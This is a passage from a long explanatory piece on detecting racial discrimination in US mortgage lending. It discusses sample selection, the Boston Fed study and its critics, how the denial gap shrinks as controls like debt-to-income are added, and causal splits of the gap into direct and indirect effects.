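More generally, when a trait makes a bad outcome more likely, the sample exaggerates discrimination if race multiplies the chance of entering it by more for people with the trait than for people without it, and understates discrimination if race multiplies that chance by less. The proofs by Knox and colleagues are still correct, but their third assumption excludes cases like this one. An auditor therefore needs evidence about who is missing from a sample to say which way it errs.

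### People who never apply

HMDA data are better than stop records in one respect, because they include denied applications as well as approved ones. But they omit people who contact a lender and never apply.

Suppose the lender in the job-stability example talks 250 of the 500 unstable Black customers out of applying, and discourages nobody else. It denies 150 of the remaining 750 Black applicants, or 20%, compared with 15% of White applicants. The raw gap is now 5 points, although every Black applicant still faces a 10-point penalty. Without the penalty, the lender would deny only 10% of Black applicants and would appear to favour them. Among everyone who contacted the lender, 400 of 1,000 Black customers end up without a loan, compared with 150 of 1,000 White customers.

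Bhutta and colleagues used credit checks to look for discouragement of this kind. When a lender checks a mortgage shopper's credit, the check leaves a record called an inquiry. The National Mortgage Database, a 5% sample of US mortgages linked to credit files, contains these records along with borrowers' race and ethnicity. For each racial group and credit score band, the researchers divided the number of HMDA applications by the number of borrowers with at least one inquiry. A low ratio means that many people drop out between the credit check and the application. The inquiries in effect provide a count of the people who reached the stage before the HMDA records begin, which police researchers lack for their own data.

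People with low scores were much less likely to apply after an inquiry, and the gap was similar in every group. In the lower two of the three score bands, Black borrowers were somewhat more likely than White borrowers to apply, and in the top band there was little difference. Hispanic borrowers were less likely to apply in all three bands, though this may be partly because the database contains too many Hispanic borrowers relative to the HMDA data. Counting inquiries instead of borrowers gave similar patterns.

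Lenders could also discourage people before checking their credit. Bhutta and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Hanson and others in which lenders treated minority customers worse at this stage, including by not replying to them. If this were common enough, minority borrowers should have fewer credit inquiries. In the middle of 2020, just over 20% of existing borrowers had at least one inquiry, and the share differed little between groups.

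These results are evidence against large-scale discouragement of Black borrowers, but only among people who already had a mortgage. First-time buyers, who have less experience of lenders and may be easier to discourage, do not appear in the inquiry data. The test also covers only six months, during a refinancing boom that the researchers chose because it made the two datasets easier to compare. And similar application rates do not prove that the same kinds of people apply. A lender could discourage equal numbers from two groups, but only the risky members of one and a random selection of the other. To test a particular lender, an auditor would need that lender's log of inquiries, including those that did not lead to an application.

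### Applications that drop out of the study

Applicants can also drop out of the sample after they apply. Bhutta and colleagues exclude applications that the customer withdrew or never completed, because the lender made no credit decision on them. This makes sense for a study of decisions, but it can hide the effects of poor service. If a loan officer helps White applicants find a missing tax return but leaves Black applicants to manage alone, some Black applicants will give up. Those who finish may be unusually organised or have simpler finances, so the underwriter denies fewer of them.

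A lender can also record an unfinished application as a denial, with "incomplete" as the stated reason, and the application then stays in the study. Two lenders that treat customers identically could therefore have different denial gaps if they record unfinished applications differently. An auditor can check for this by also comparing the share of all applications that end in a loan, which does not depend on how the lender labels the rest.

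The main sample also leaves out the roughly 10% of otherwise eligible applications without a recommendation from one of the three main automated underwriting systems. Lenders deny most of these, and minority applicants are more likely to be among them. Including them raises the raw Black–White gap from about 9 points to nearly 12. To test whether the exclusion hid discrimination, Bhutta and colleagues estimated the gap with and without these applications, using all their controls except the software's recommendation. The two adjusted gaps were similar, which suggests that this exclusion matters little. However, both estimates control for DTI, so the test can't detect discrimination that controlling for DTI hides.

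### Interest rates and defaults

A study of interest rates can include only people who received an offer, and usually only those who took out the loan. Suppose a fair rate is 6.5% for applicants with large cash reserves and 7% for those with small ones. A lender approves White applicants of both kinds in equal numbers but approves Black applicants only if they have large reserves, and then charges them an extra 0.25 percentage points. Both groups pay 6.75% on average. A researcher without data on reserves would find no difference in interest rates, although every Black borrower pays too much.

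The effect of selection depends on how many people it removes. If the 2-point adjusted denial gap for Black applicants were entirely due to discrimination, and everyone denied because of it would have paid an interest rate one point above the average borrower's, their absence would lower the average rate for Black borrowers by only about 0.02 points. Selection at the approval stage could therefore hide a difference as large as the 0.01 points that Bhutta and colleagues measured for Black borrowers, but probably not a much larger one. This estimate excludes people who were discouraged from applying or gave up on the paperwork.

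Selection can be a bigger problem in studies of default, which usually cover only funded loans. An auditor might use such a study to decide whether DTI predicts repayment well enough to justify controlling for it. Suppose 1,000 people with a low DTI and 1,000 with a high DTI apply, and half of each group have large reserves.

| Applicants | Default rate with large reserves | Default rate with small reserves | Default rate if all got loans | Default rate among funded loans |
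|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low DTI | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| High DTI | 5% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The lender funds everyone with a low DTI, but funds people with a high DTI only if they have large reserves. A high DTI appears to make borrowers slightly safer among funded loans, although it makes them considerably riskier among all applicants. This happens because the study includes only approved people, and approval is a collider that DTI and reserves both affect. An auditor who relied on the funded loans would wrongly conclude that the lender has no reason to consider DTI.

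The same selection complicates outcome tests, which look for discrimination by comparing how well each group's funded loans perform. Blattner and Nelson reduce the problem by using defaults on other debts, but this works only for rejected applicants who have such debts, and it assumes that how people repay those debts predicts well how they would have repaid a mortgage.

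## What happens to the mortgage denial gap as controls are added

An auditor cannot solve the problem of bad controls by dropping all controls, because a raw denial gap is also misleading. Suppose a lender does not consider race and denies 40% of applicants who have missed payments and 5% of everyone else. If 30% of its Black applicants and 10% of its White applicants have missed payments, it denies 15.5% of Black applicants and 8.5% of White applicants, and the whole 7-point gap is omitted-variable bias.

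Researchers have argued since the early 1990s about how much of the real gap has this kind of explanation.

### The Boston Fed study

The first year for which lenders had to report each applicant's race and the outcome of each application was 1990. That year, they denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as White applicants. In Boston, they denied high-income minority applicants more often than low-income White applicants. Lenders replied that the data did not include credit histories, debt burdens or loan-to-value ratios.

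In *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tested this reply by collecting the missing information. They asked underwriters and bank examiners which facts matter in a lending decision, then asked 131 lenders for 38 further facts about every Black or Hispanic applicant for a conventional home purchase loan in 1990 and about a random sample of White applicants. According to Browne and Tootell, two of the economists involved, the final sample had more than 700 minority applicants and 2,300 White ones.

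The researchers used a logit regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of denial (the chance of denial divided by the chance of approval). Lenders had denied 11% of White applicants, and the 1992 paper estimated that they would have denied 17% of minority applicants with the same characteristics, a gap of 6 points. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 1996 is better known for a gap of about 8 points. In a summary by the Boston Fed (2020), the raw gap of 18 points fell to just over 8 after controls. Lenders denied 28% of minority applicants and would have denied 20% of White applicants with the same characteristics.

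The two figures differ mainly because they describe different people. Raising the denial rate from 11% to 17% multiplies the odds of denial by about 1.7. Applying the same multiplier to a 20% denial rate gives about 29%, close to the later figure. A constant effect on the odds produces a larger gap in percentage points among riskier applicants.

Munnell and colleagues also suggested how the gap arose. Minority applicants with unblemished records had about a 97% chance of approval. But fewer than 20% of borrowers had no blemish, and more than half of the applications exceeded one of the benchmarks then in use (28% of income for housing costs and 36% for all debts). Lenders could excuse a high DTI by citing a compensating factor, such as a large down payment, and they seemed more willing to overlook flaws for White applicants. This difference in treatment is hard to detect by reading files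 one at a time, because nearly every file contains a flaw that could justify a denial.

### The critics and the replies

Some critics argued that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, minority borrowers should default less often, yet foreclosure rates were similar in Boston's minority and White neighbourhoods. Browne and Tootell replied with a hypothetical example in which a lender accepts White applicants with up to a 5% chance of default but minority applicants only up to 4%. If fewer of the minority applicants are very safe, the approved minority borrowers can still default slightly more often on average (2.4% against 2.3%). The foreclosure figures also did not record the owners' race, and more than half of the minority applicants in the study planned to buy in mostly White areas.

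Others said that important variables were missing. Several of these, such as liquid assets, were in the data and had no significant effect on denials. Loan staff had told the researchers that they paid little attention to assets because the values are hard to verify.

Two other survey answers raise a more difficult problem: whether the lender had been unable to verify some of the applicant's information, and whether the applicant's credit history met the lender's guidelines. The Boston Fed's regressions omitted both. When Browne and Tootell added the verification answer, the race coefficient barely changed. Adding the guidelines answer reduced the coefficient by about one standard deviation, but it remained significant at the 1% level. Some critics got larger reductions. Dietrich (2003) reports in *Under-specified Models and Detection of Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* that the race effect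 shrank or disappeared when critics added the information they considered missing.

But the guidelines answer is a bad control. Lenders' staff gave it after the decision, when they knew whether the loan had been denied. When Browne and Tootell tried predicting the answer from the other variables, they found that it depended on LTV and debt ratios, which are not part of a credit history, and that it was strongly related to race even among applicants with similar recorded credit problems. Staff had apparently reported whether the applicant was acceptable overall, so controlling for their answer comes close to controlling for the decision. The verification answer is more ambiguous. It is a legitimate control if the applicant had no documents, but not if the loan officer never asked for them.

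American Banker's *Critique of Boston lending study missed the mark*, a rejoinder to the Boston Fed, alleged many errors in the data and argued that using matched samples greatly reduced the statistical significance of race. Browne and Tootell replied that most of the alleged errors were not errors and that the rest did not affect the results. The drop in significance doesn't by itself show that the gap shrank, because matching usually discards people who have no close counterpart, and a smaller sample lowers statistical significance even if the gap stays the same.

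Yezer, Phillips and Trost (1994) objected to treating LTV as fixed. An applicant who learns that the lender plans to reject her may increase her down payment, which lowers her LTV. LTV then depends partly on the expected decision, so controlling for it could exaggerate the effect of race. Browne and Tootell doubted that many buyers had the money to do this, since Americans who had owned their homes for less than two years had median liquid assets of only $1,036 in 1990. They also replaced each applicant's LTV with a value predicted from other characteristics, including income and potential work experience, and race remained statistically significant.

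They added that bargaining causes no bias if it ends before the lender decides. For example, a lender may advise an applicant to put more money down and then judge the application with its new LTV. This is a good defence of the regression as a test of the final decision. But if loan officers give that advice mainly to White applicants, the lender's discrimination has changed LTV, and the adjusted gap of 8 points leaves out the effect of that change on denials.

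### Missing variables can push the estimate either way

Both sides of the Boston debate mostly assumed that a missing variable would make discrimination look worse than it was. Dietrich checked this with data from 18 fair lending examinations by the OCC. Examiners had access to each bank's policies and loan files, so they could model its decisions using the factors its underwriters considered. Dietrich treated these full models as correct, removed variables from them, and recorded how the estimated effects of race changed.

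| Variables removed | Race estimates that rose | Race estimates that fell |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 105 (56%) | 84 (44%) |
| All removable variables at once | 23 (74%) | 8 (26%) |

Leaving variables out usually made the race estimate larger, but exceptions were common. Even removing past mortgage delinquencies, whose effect might seem predictable, raised the estimate only 53% of the time. An auditor who finds no gap with a short list of controls therefore can't assume that a longer list would also show none.

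Part of the reason is a quirk of logit regression. Suppose half of the applicants in each group have missed payments, and being Black doubles the odds of denial whether or not someone has missed any. If the lender denies 10% of White applicants without missed payments and 50% of those with them, or 30% overall, then it denies 18% and 67% of the same groups of Black applicants, or 42% overall. If the auditor leaves out missed payments, being Black appears to multiply the odds by only 1.7, even though missed payments are equally common in both groups. A regression in percentage points avoids this problem, since the average gap is 12 points whether or not the auditor includes missed payments.

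Among the variables that examiners used for at least two banks, only "compensating factors" had a consistent effect on the race estimates, which rose whenever it was removed. Dietrich treats this rise as omitted-variable bias because he assumes that the full model is right. But underwriters have a lot of discretion over compensating factors. If they look harder for reasons to approve White applicants, as Munnell and colleagues suspected, the full model hides discrimination that the shorter one reveals. Dietrich also kept DTI, LTV and credit score in every model where the bank had considered them, so his results don't show what happens when an auditor removes DTI.

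### From 9 points to 2

The best recent evidence comes from the national study by Bhutta and colleagues, in which lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The gap in the regression is 9.1 percentage points rather than 10 because those rates are rounded. The researchers then added controls in two steps.

| Controls | Black–White gap | Hispanic–White gap | Asian–White gap | Variation in decisions explained |
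|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 points | 2.9 points | 1.2 points | 1% |
| AUS recommendation | 4.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.1 points | 23% |
| AUS recommendation, credit score, DTI, LTV and other features | 2.0 points | 0.9 points | 1.4 points | 40% |

The AUS recommendation comes from software that is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. It was unfavourable for 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White ones, so lenders that followed the software would have produced almost the same raw gap. Controlling for the recommendation cuts the Black–White gap by more than half but raises the Asian–White gap, because Asian applicants got slightly better recommendations than White applicants and lenders still denied them more often.

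The software calculates the recommendation partly from DTI and LTV, though, so anything the lender's staff did to those ratios can affect it. The recommendation is therefore not independent evidence of an applicant's risk, and the drop from 9.1 to 4.3 points could already include hidden discrimination.

Bhutta and colleagues next compared applicants in narrow bins, one percentage point wide for DTI between 30% and 60% and ten points wide for credit scores above 580. Bins this narrow can pick up sharp limits, such as a 50% ceiling on DTI. The HMDA fields available before 2018 explain little of the gap, so most of the drop comes from the newer fields. But the main results add credit score, DTI and LTV at the same time, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from adjusting for DTI.

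The researchers also added the applicant's census tract to check for redlining. This control would be wrong in the final estimate because controlling for neighbourhood can hide redlining, but for the same reason it was useful as a diagnostic. If redlining were widespread, the gap should have fallen when they added the tract, but it hardly changed.

Bhutta and colleagues attribute the difference between their remaining gap of 2 points and Boston's 8 to better compliance with fair lending law, since both studies controlled for detailed loan features. That seems plausible, but the comparison is rough. The Boston study covered home purchases in one metropolitan area and combined Black and Hispanic applicants, while the later one covers the whole country and includes refinancing. The raw gaps also differ, at 18 points in Boston and 9 in the later study. The controls left about 44% of the gap unexplained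 in Boston and 22% in the later study, so the unexplained share fell by about half, while the unexplained gap in points fell by three quarters.

### Whether the last 2 points are discrimination

Bhutta and colleagues think even 2 points overstates disparate treatment. They first used the AUS to check for missing variables. Among applicants with the same recorded features, the software was 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for White ones. Because the software cannot use race, this difference must come from something that HMDA data omit, such as cash reserves. Lenders can respond to the same thing.

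The main test compares strict and lenient lenders. For example, suppose two lenders both ignore race, and among applicants with the same recorded features, 30% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants have small reserves. The lenient lender ignores reserves, and the strict one denies everyone whose reserves are small. The strict lender therefore denies an extra 30% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants, which gives it an adjusted gap of 10 points, while the lenient lender has no gap. If reserves or similar factors missing from the data explain the real gap, stricter lenders should have larger gaps.

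The researchers measured the strictness of each of the 100 largest lenders by how often it denied White applicants compared with how often the average lender denied White applicants with the same features. Using only White applicants keeps any mistreatment of minority applicants out of the measure. They then estimated each lender's adjusted gap. Strictness had a correlation of 0.63 with the Black–White gap, which averaged 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 among the most lenient third.

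This finding depends on risky applicants not being concentrated at strict lenders, and they don't appear to be. White applicants at strict lenders had an average credit score of 718, compared with 712 at lenient ones. Among White applicants with the same recorded features, the software was no more likely to recommend against those at strict lenders. Lenders that were strict with White applicants were also strict with Black applicants. In a smaller set of lenders whose government-backed loans the researchers could follow, fewer borrowers at the stricter lenders fell 60 days behind within a year, even among loans with similar DTI, LTV and credit score. Strict lenders therefore seem to screen for something that predicts repayment.

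Still, discrimination could produce the same correlation. Suppose every lender denies Black applicants a fifth more often than White applicants with the same qualifications. A lender that denies 5% of White applicants then has a gap of 1 point, and one that denies 18% has a gap of 3.6 points. The strictness figures imply roughly these denial rates for the most lenient and strictest thirds, where the measured gaps were 0.7 and 3.8 points. A constant proportional penalty therefore fits these averages about as well as missing data on reserves does.

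The results for other groups add to the doubt. The software treated Hispanic applicants the same as White applicants with the same recorded features, and Asian applicants almost the same, so there is little sign that either group was riskier in ways it could measure. Yet the correlation between strictness and the adjusted gap was 0.50 for Hispanic applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants. The missing factor for these groups would have to be something outside the software, such as difficulty verifying documents, which poor service from loan officers can also cause. Missing risk factors probably explain some of the 2 points for Black applicants, but the test does not establish how much.

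Bhutta and colleagues also checked whether the gaps were larger where they would expect more prejudice. The gaps were no larger in counties dominated by a few lenders, where discrimination should be easier to get away with. At online lenders that automate more of the process, the Black–White gap was 1.9 points larger than elsewhere, though one would expect a smaller gap there if biased loan officers were the main cause. They kept their conclusion in the 2025 *Journal of Finance* version.

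### Why another study found 7 to 10 points

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, choose their controls differently. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee lenders against losses on the loans they buy, for a fee. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), which summarizes an earlier version of the paper, the fee depends on the borrower's credit score and loan-to-value ratio (LTV). Two borrowers with the same score and LTV therefore present the lender with the same credit risk, and any difference in their interest rates comes from the lender's own pricing.

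Under this rule, an auditor of interest rates should control only for credit score and LTV, and so should leave out DTI. She doesn't need to know how DTI came about, because the lender has no credit risk left to justify using it. Bartlett and colleagues also count it as discrimination if a lender raises minority borrowers' costs by charging more to people who are unlikely to shop around. In the earlier version, they found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more on home purchase loans and 0.036 points more on refinancing. In the published version, they put the total cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year.

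The rule works less well for denials. A guarantee helps a lender only if Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac will take the loan, and their software considers DTI and reserves before recommending approval. A lender that turns down someone with a DTI of 60% probably could not have gotten a guarantee for that loan. Bartlett and colleagues estimate denial gaps of 7 to 10 percentage points, but Bhutta and colleagues point out that these estimates do not control for credit scores and other important underwriting factors. Since the older HMDA fields explain so little of the gap in the 2018 and 2019 data, missing controls probably account for most of the difference between the two studies. Bartlett and colleagues' larger estimates could include discrimination that works through DTI, but they also include the effect of real differences in credit history.

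A third estimate is harder to reconcile. As Bhutta and colleagues report, Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2023) also found a 7-point Black–White gap without controlling for credit score, LTV or DTI. They used changes in the timing of loan closings within each month to argue that at least half of the gap was disparate treatment. That would be at least 3.5 points, and Bhutta and colleagues consider even 2 points too high.

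### Analyses of 2023 and 2024 data

Chernin and colleagues work for Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that provides analysis for litigation, and they argue what a lender's defence would argue. They randomly selected ten large lenders from the public 2024 HMDA data and estimated each one's Black–White denial gap with no controls, then with DTI, then with LTV, income and other features as well. The gap shrank when they added DTI and, on average, shrank further with the full set. At all ten lenders, a larger share of Black than White applicants had a DTI of 50% or more. The model's fit improved most at the lender where that difference was greatest.

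They conclude that the model without controls wrongly attributed an effect of DTI to race. That follows only if the lender did not cause the difference in DTI, and their data contain no information about that.

Chernin and colleagues also stress that omitted variables could be biasing their results, because their models explained at most 56% of the variation in any lender's decisions (the R-squared). Such bias is possible, but a low R-squared isn't evidence of it. Random inconsistency among underwriters lowers R-squared without biasing the race estimate, as long as it is unrelated to race. A high R-squared doesn't rule out error either. In the earlier overtime example, recorded DTI explained every decision, and controlling for it hid the entire 10-point gap.

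The firm recommends confirming any statistical finding by reading loan files. This makes sense for facts that HMDA data omit, such as bankruptcies. But the Boston researchers' warning still applies, because a reviewer will usually find some flaw in a denied applicant's file. File review is more useful if the reviewer also reads approved files with similar flaws.

Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026), in *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, reach the opposite conclusion from similar public data. They studied 103,481 applications in the Chicago area from 2023, of which lenders denied 38.6% from Black applicants and 20.9% from White applicants. An algorithm sorted most of the applications into five clusters by income, loan amount, DTI and LTV. These are the results for the four clusters in which they report Black applicants' denial rates:

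| Average income | Average DTI | White denial rate | Black denial rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 63.6% | 76.8% | 84.9% | 8.1 points |
| $104,000 | 34.5% | 20.3% | 44.8% | 24.5 points |
| $225,000 | 31.4% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 16.0 points |
| $519,000 | 30.6% | 10.2% | 26.4% | 16.2 points |

Rathod and colleagues describe the remaining gaps as discrimination that persists after controlling for these features. But applicants in the same cluster are matched much less closely than applicants in the same one-point DTI bin. They can have quite different debts, and one group can be concentrated at the riskier end. Rathod and colleagues also acknowledge that the public data omit credit scores. Given the 41-point difference in average scores nationally, this omission could account for much of the remaining gaps.

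They also searched the data for combinations of characteristics that predict denial. A high debt-to-income ratio was the strongest predictor, and lenders denied 67% of the applicants who had one. No combination involving race appeared, but the search could not have found a rule linking Black applicants to denial, because it ignored combinations that covered less than 10% of applications and denied Black applicants made up only about 6%.

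### What the drop means under each account of DTI

Each of these studies tests whether the denial gap shrinks as controls are added. If it shrinks after adding debt-to-income ratio (DTI), the interpretation depends on why DTI differs between the groups.

| Why Black applicants have higher recorded DTI | What adding DTI removes from the gap | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| They owed more relative to income before they met the lender, for reasons unrelated to discrimination | Omitted-variable bias | Unequal treatment by the lender, if no other factor is missing |
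| Employers or earlier lenders had discriminated against them | Inequality that this lender did not cause | Unequal treatment by this lender, but only part of the lifetime effect of race |
| The lender's staff undercounted their income or gave them less help | The lender's own discrimination | Only the discrimination that does not work through DTI |
| Race and an unrecorded trait that also affects denial both influence DTI | A mixture of real effects and collider error | An estimate that may be too high or too low |

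More than one row of the table can be true of the same lender. In the national data, adding all the controls removed 7.1 points of the Black–White gap. Some of that surely reflects credit scores, which an outside company calculates. The survey comparison of borrowers' stated incomes with lenders' records makes it unlikely that undercounted income explains most of the DTI difference among people who got loans. But none of these studies directly measures how much of the 7.1 points came from the lenders' own handling of DTI. The 9 million applications make the estimate precise, but they don't make any row more likely than the others.

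An auditor with the confidential data could narrow the question by reordering the controls, starting with credit score and other features that the lender did not influence, then adding DTI, and finally the AUS recommendation, because the software uses DTI to produce it. If the gap barely moves when she adds DTI, controlling for DTI probably hides little discrimination, unless two influences cancel out. If the gap falls by several points, she needs to find out how the lender arrived at those ratios. The size of the fall also depends on what she has already controlled for, so assigning a definite share of the gap to DTI, as a 2026 study of New York applications does, requires further assumptions.

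## Splitting a denial gap into direct and indirect effects

Assigning a share of a denial gap to DTI is a causal claim, and its meaning depends on how the auditor defines direct and indirect effects. In the linear case there was only one way to split the gap, because it equaled b + p × c. But that formula assumed that a high DTI hurts applicants of both groups equally. The Boston researchers suspected otherwise, because lenders seemed more willing to excuse a high DTI for White applicants.

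Here is an invented lender of that kind:

| Applicants | White denials | Black denials | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low DTI | 40 of 800 (5%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | 0 points |
| High DTI | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 20 points |
| All | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 225 of 1,000 (22.5%) | 14.5 points |

We assume for now that race caused the difference in DTI and that no unrecorded factor affects both DTI and denial. Even then, there is more than one correct way to split the 14.5 points into direct and indirect effects.

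### Three kinds of direct effect

Let Y(b, d) be 1 if the lender would deny an applicant it perceived as Black with a recorded DTI of d, and 0 if it would approve her. Y(w, d) is defined the same way for an applicant perceived as White. D(b) and D(w) are the DTIs the same applicant would have on file if she were perceived as Black and as White, respectively.

The controlled direct effect fixes DTI at a single value for everyone:

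CDE(d) = E[Y(b, d) − Y(w, d)]

For this lender, the controlled direct effect is 0 at a low DTI and 20 points at a high one. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant can block the path through DTI but not the direct path, as Pearl points out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001).

Pearl's alternative is the natural direct effect, which lets each applicant keep the DTI she would have had if the lender had perceived her as White:

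NDE = E[Y(b, D(w)) − Y(w, D(w))]

The natural indirect effect then changes only the DTI:

NIE = E[Y(b, D(b)) − Y(b, D(w))]

A fifth of White applicants have a high DTI, so the direct effect is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, and the indirect effect is (0.5 − 0.2) × (40 − 5) = 10.5 points. The auditor could just as well hold DTI at D(b). The direct effect is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, and the indirect effect is (0.5 − 0.2) × (20 − 5) = 4.5 points. Both versions add up to the same 14.5-point gap, but unequal treatment accounts for 28% of it in the first and 69% in the second.

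Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. The White denial rate would rise by 4 points if underwriters treated White files the way they treat Black ones, and the Black denial rate would fall by 10 points if they treated Black files the way they treat White ones. An auditor counting the loans Black applicants lost to unequal treatment needs the second figure. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, recommend presenting both splits when the aim is only to describe the effect.

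Natural effects involve a Black applicant whom the lender treats as Black but who has the DTI she would have had as White, which nobody can know. The interventional direct effect instead uses a DTI drawn at random from White applicants with the same background characteristics, which an experiment could do, at least in principle. For the lender in the table, this direct effect is again 4 points. The matching indirect effect, 10.5 points, estimates how far the Black denial rate would fall if some reform gave Black applicants the same distribution of DTIs as White applicants.

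*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) shows that with random draws, the interventional indirect effect can be large even if race affects nobody's loan decision through DTI. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are wealthy. Staff inflate the DTIs of wealthy Black applicants past the limit, but the underwriter ignores DTI for wealthy applicants and approves them all. The other applicants have low DTIs whatever their race, and would be denied only if their DTIs were high. Race therefore causes no denials. But half of the Black applicants' DTIs are high, so if every applicant were given one of those DTIs at random, half of the less wealthy applicants would be denied. That is a quarter of all applicants, which makes the indirect effect 25 percentage points. Drawing DTIs separately within each wealth group would reduce the effect to zero, but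 the auditor would need data on wealth.

### What each effect requires

All of these quantities describe decisions that nobody observed, so estimating them takes assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues arrange the effects by how much an auditor must assume. Leaving out some technical conditions, the list for a lending audit is:

| Effect | No unmeasured common cause of group and denial | No unmeasured common cause of DTI and denial | No unmeasured common cause of group and DTI | No common cause of DTI and denial that group itself affects |
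|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Required | | | |
| Controlled direct | Required | Required | | |
| Interventional | Required | Required | Required | |
| Natural | Required | Required | Required | Required |

The last column matters when staff steer Black applicants to a different loan product. Race then affects the product, and the product affects both DTI, through FHA insurance premiums, and denial, through different approval standards. The main practical advantage of interventional effects is that an auditor can still estimate them in this case, whereas she can't estimate natural effects even with perfect records of who got which product. When no variable like loan product exists and the auditor has measured every other common cause, natural and interventional effects are equal.

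The condition in the second column is harder to meet with mortgage data. Every kind of direct effect requires it, because an unmeasured cause of both DTI and denial, such as job stability, turns DTI into a collider. Even an experiment that assigned perceived race at random from first contact wouldn't meet this condition, since it wouldn't assign DTI at random. Other factors missing from HMDA data, such as cash reserves, could plausibly affect both DTI and the decision.

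### Fair and unfair paths

An indirect effect through DTI also lumps together things that an auditor may want to keep apart:

race → pay → recorded DTI → denial

race → overtime left out of the file → recorded DTI → denial

An employer is responsible for the first and the lender for the second. A path-specific effect measures only the influence of race along chosen paths. Pearl defines it as the effect of changing race along those paths while keeping it at its original value along all the others.

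Some path-specific effects can't be estimated even without hidden common causes. Suppose an auditor wants the effect that runs from race to loan product to DTI to denial, but not the one that runs from race to loan product straight to denial. The same applicant would need an FHA loan for the DTI calculation and a conventional loan for the denial decision. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) shows that this conflict can arise for indirect paths but never for the direct path.

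Someone also has to choose which paths count as discrimination. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to choose. A sceptic treats every path from race to the decision as suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", one that race influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. The paper's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. If department choice is a resolving variable, the part of the gap that it explains isn't discrimination. A more benevolent observer accepts every path except those through a proxy, such as a name or the language an applicant speaks at home.

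In the earlier example, race-blind software with a 36% DTI limit denied Black applicants 30 percentage points more often than White applicants. Suppose race caused the whole difference in DTI, whether over a lifetime or at the lender. The table shows how much of the gap is unfair under each of three rules.

| Rule | If every DTI is accurate | If staff inflated 300 Black applicants' DTIs |
|---|---|---|
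| DTI is a resolving variable | 0 points | 0 points |
| Nothing is a resolving variable | 30 points | 30 points |
| Only what the applicant brought to the lender is fair | 0 points | 30 points |

The first two rules give opposite answers, and more data would not settle which is right. The third comes closest to what a regulator investigating the lender wants to know, but the loan records cannot supply its answer because they are identical in both columns. Kilbertus and colleagues prove more generally that, even after people have agreed on the resolving variables, no test using only the observed data can always determine whether the best available predictor discriminates through some other path.

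Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, resembles the second rule but applies it to individuals. A decision is fair to an applicant if she would have received the same one had her race been different and everything it affects changed accordingly. Software that relies on DTI is unfair to any applicant whose ratio would have been under the limit if she had been White. This definition counts the whole effect of race as unfair, including any part that works through debt she really owes. It also requires modeling what would have happened to each person, which Kilbertus and colleagues call a delicate task. Chiappa's later path-specific version counts only the paths that someone has declared unfair.

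Some of a gap may not be an effect of group membership at all. Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, therefore split it into three parts, adding a spurious part that comes from common causes. Take a lender that denies single applicants 13 points more often than married ones. Perhaps 6 points arise because single applicants are younger and have short credit histories, which is spurious, since age affects both. Another 4 arise because applying on one income raises DTI, which is indirect. The other 3 arise because the underwriter distrusts single people, which is direct. In the notation of *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), with group 1 compared to group 0 and W standing for the mediators, the spurious part is

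SE = P(y₀ | group 1) − P(y₀ | group 0)

where y₀ is a denial when the lender treats the applicant as a member of group 0 and her mediators take the values they would have in that group. Any difference that survives must come from something other than group membership. The full formula for the gap is

gap = spurious effect + indirect effect − direct effect of the reverse change

The minus sign is there because the indirect effect is measured from group 0's treatment, so the direct effect has to be measured in reverse, from group 1's treatment to group 0's. The first table had two splits for the same reason.

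Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, turn this split into a test. An analyst lists the paths that business necessity justifies, and the effect along every other path must be zero. So a lender could pass by showing that the direct effect is zero and persuading the analyst that the path through DTI is justified.

Who writes the list is not a mathematical question. Kilbertus's later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes marking variables as resolving or as proxies as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls". In Chockler and Halpern's scheme, a regulator decides. They illustrate the difficulty with a state government that prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because those applicants have done best in the past, a preference that shuts out many Black applicants. They also object that Kilbertus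 and colleagues consider as proxies only variables that the protected trait affects. This leaves out the religion of an applicant's parents, which is an excellent proxy for her own religion but isn't caused by it.

### A 2026 split of the New York gap

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026), a vice president for artificial intelligence at a New York credit union, applied interventional effects to the state's public HMDA mortgage data for 2022. The sample contained 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase loans, 82,721 from White applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders denied 9.5% of the White applicants and 17.0% of the Black applicants.

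| Part of the gap | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.9 points | not given |
| Direct | 1.9 points | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect | 6.1 points | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| – through DTI | 2.4 points | not given |
| – through credit score | 1.6 points | not given |
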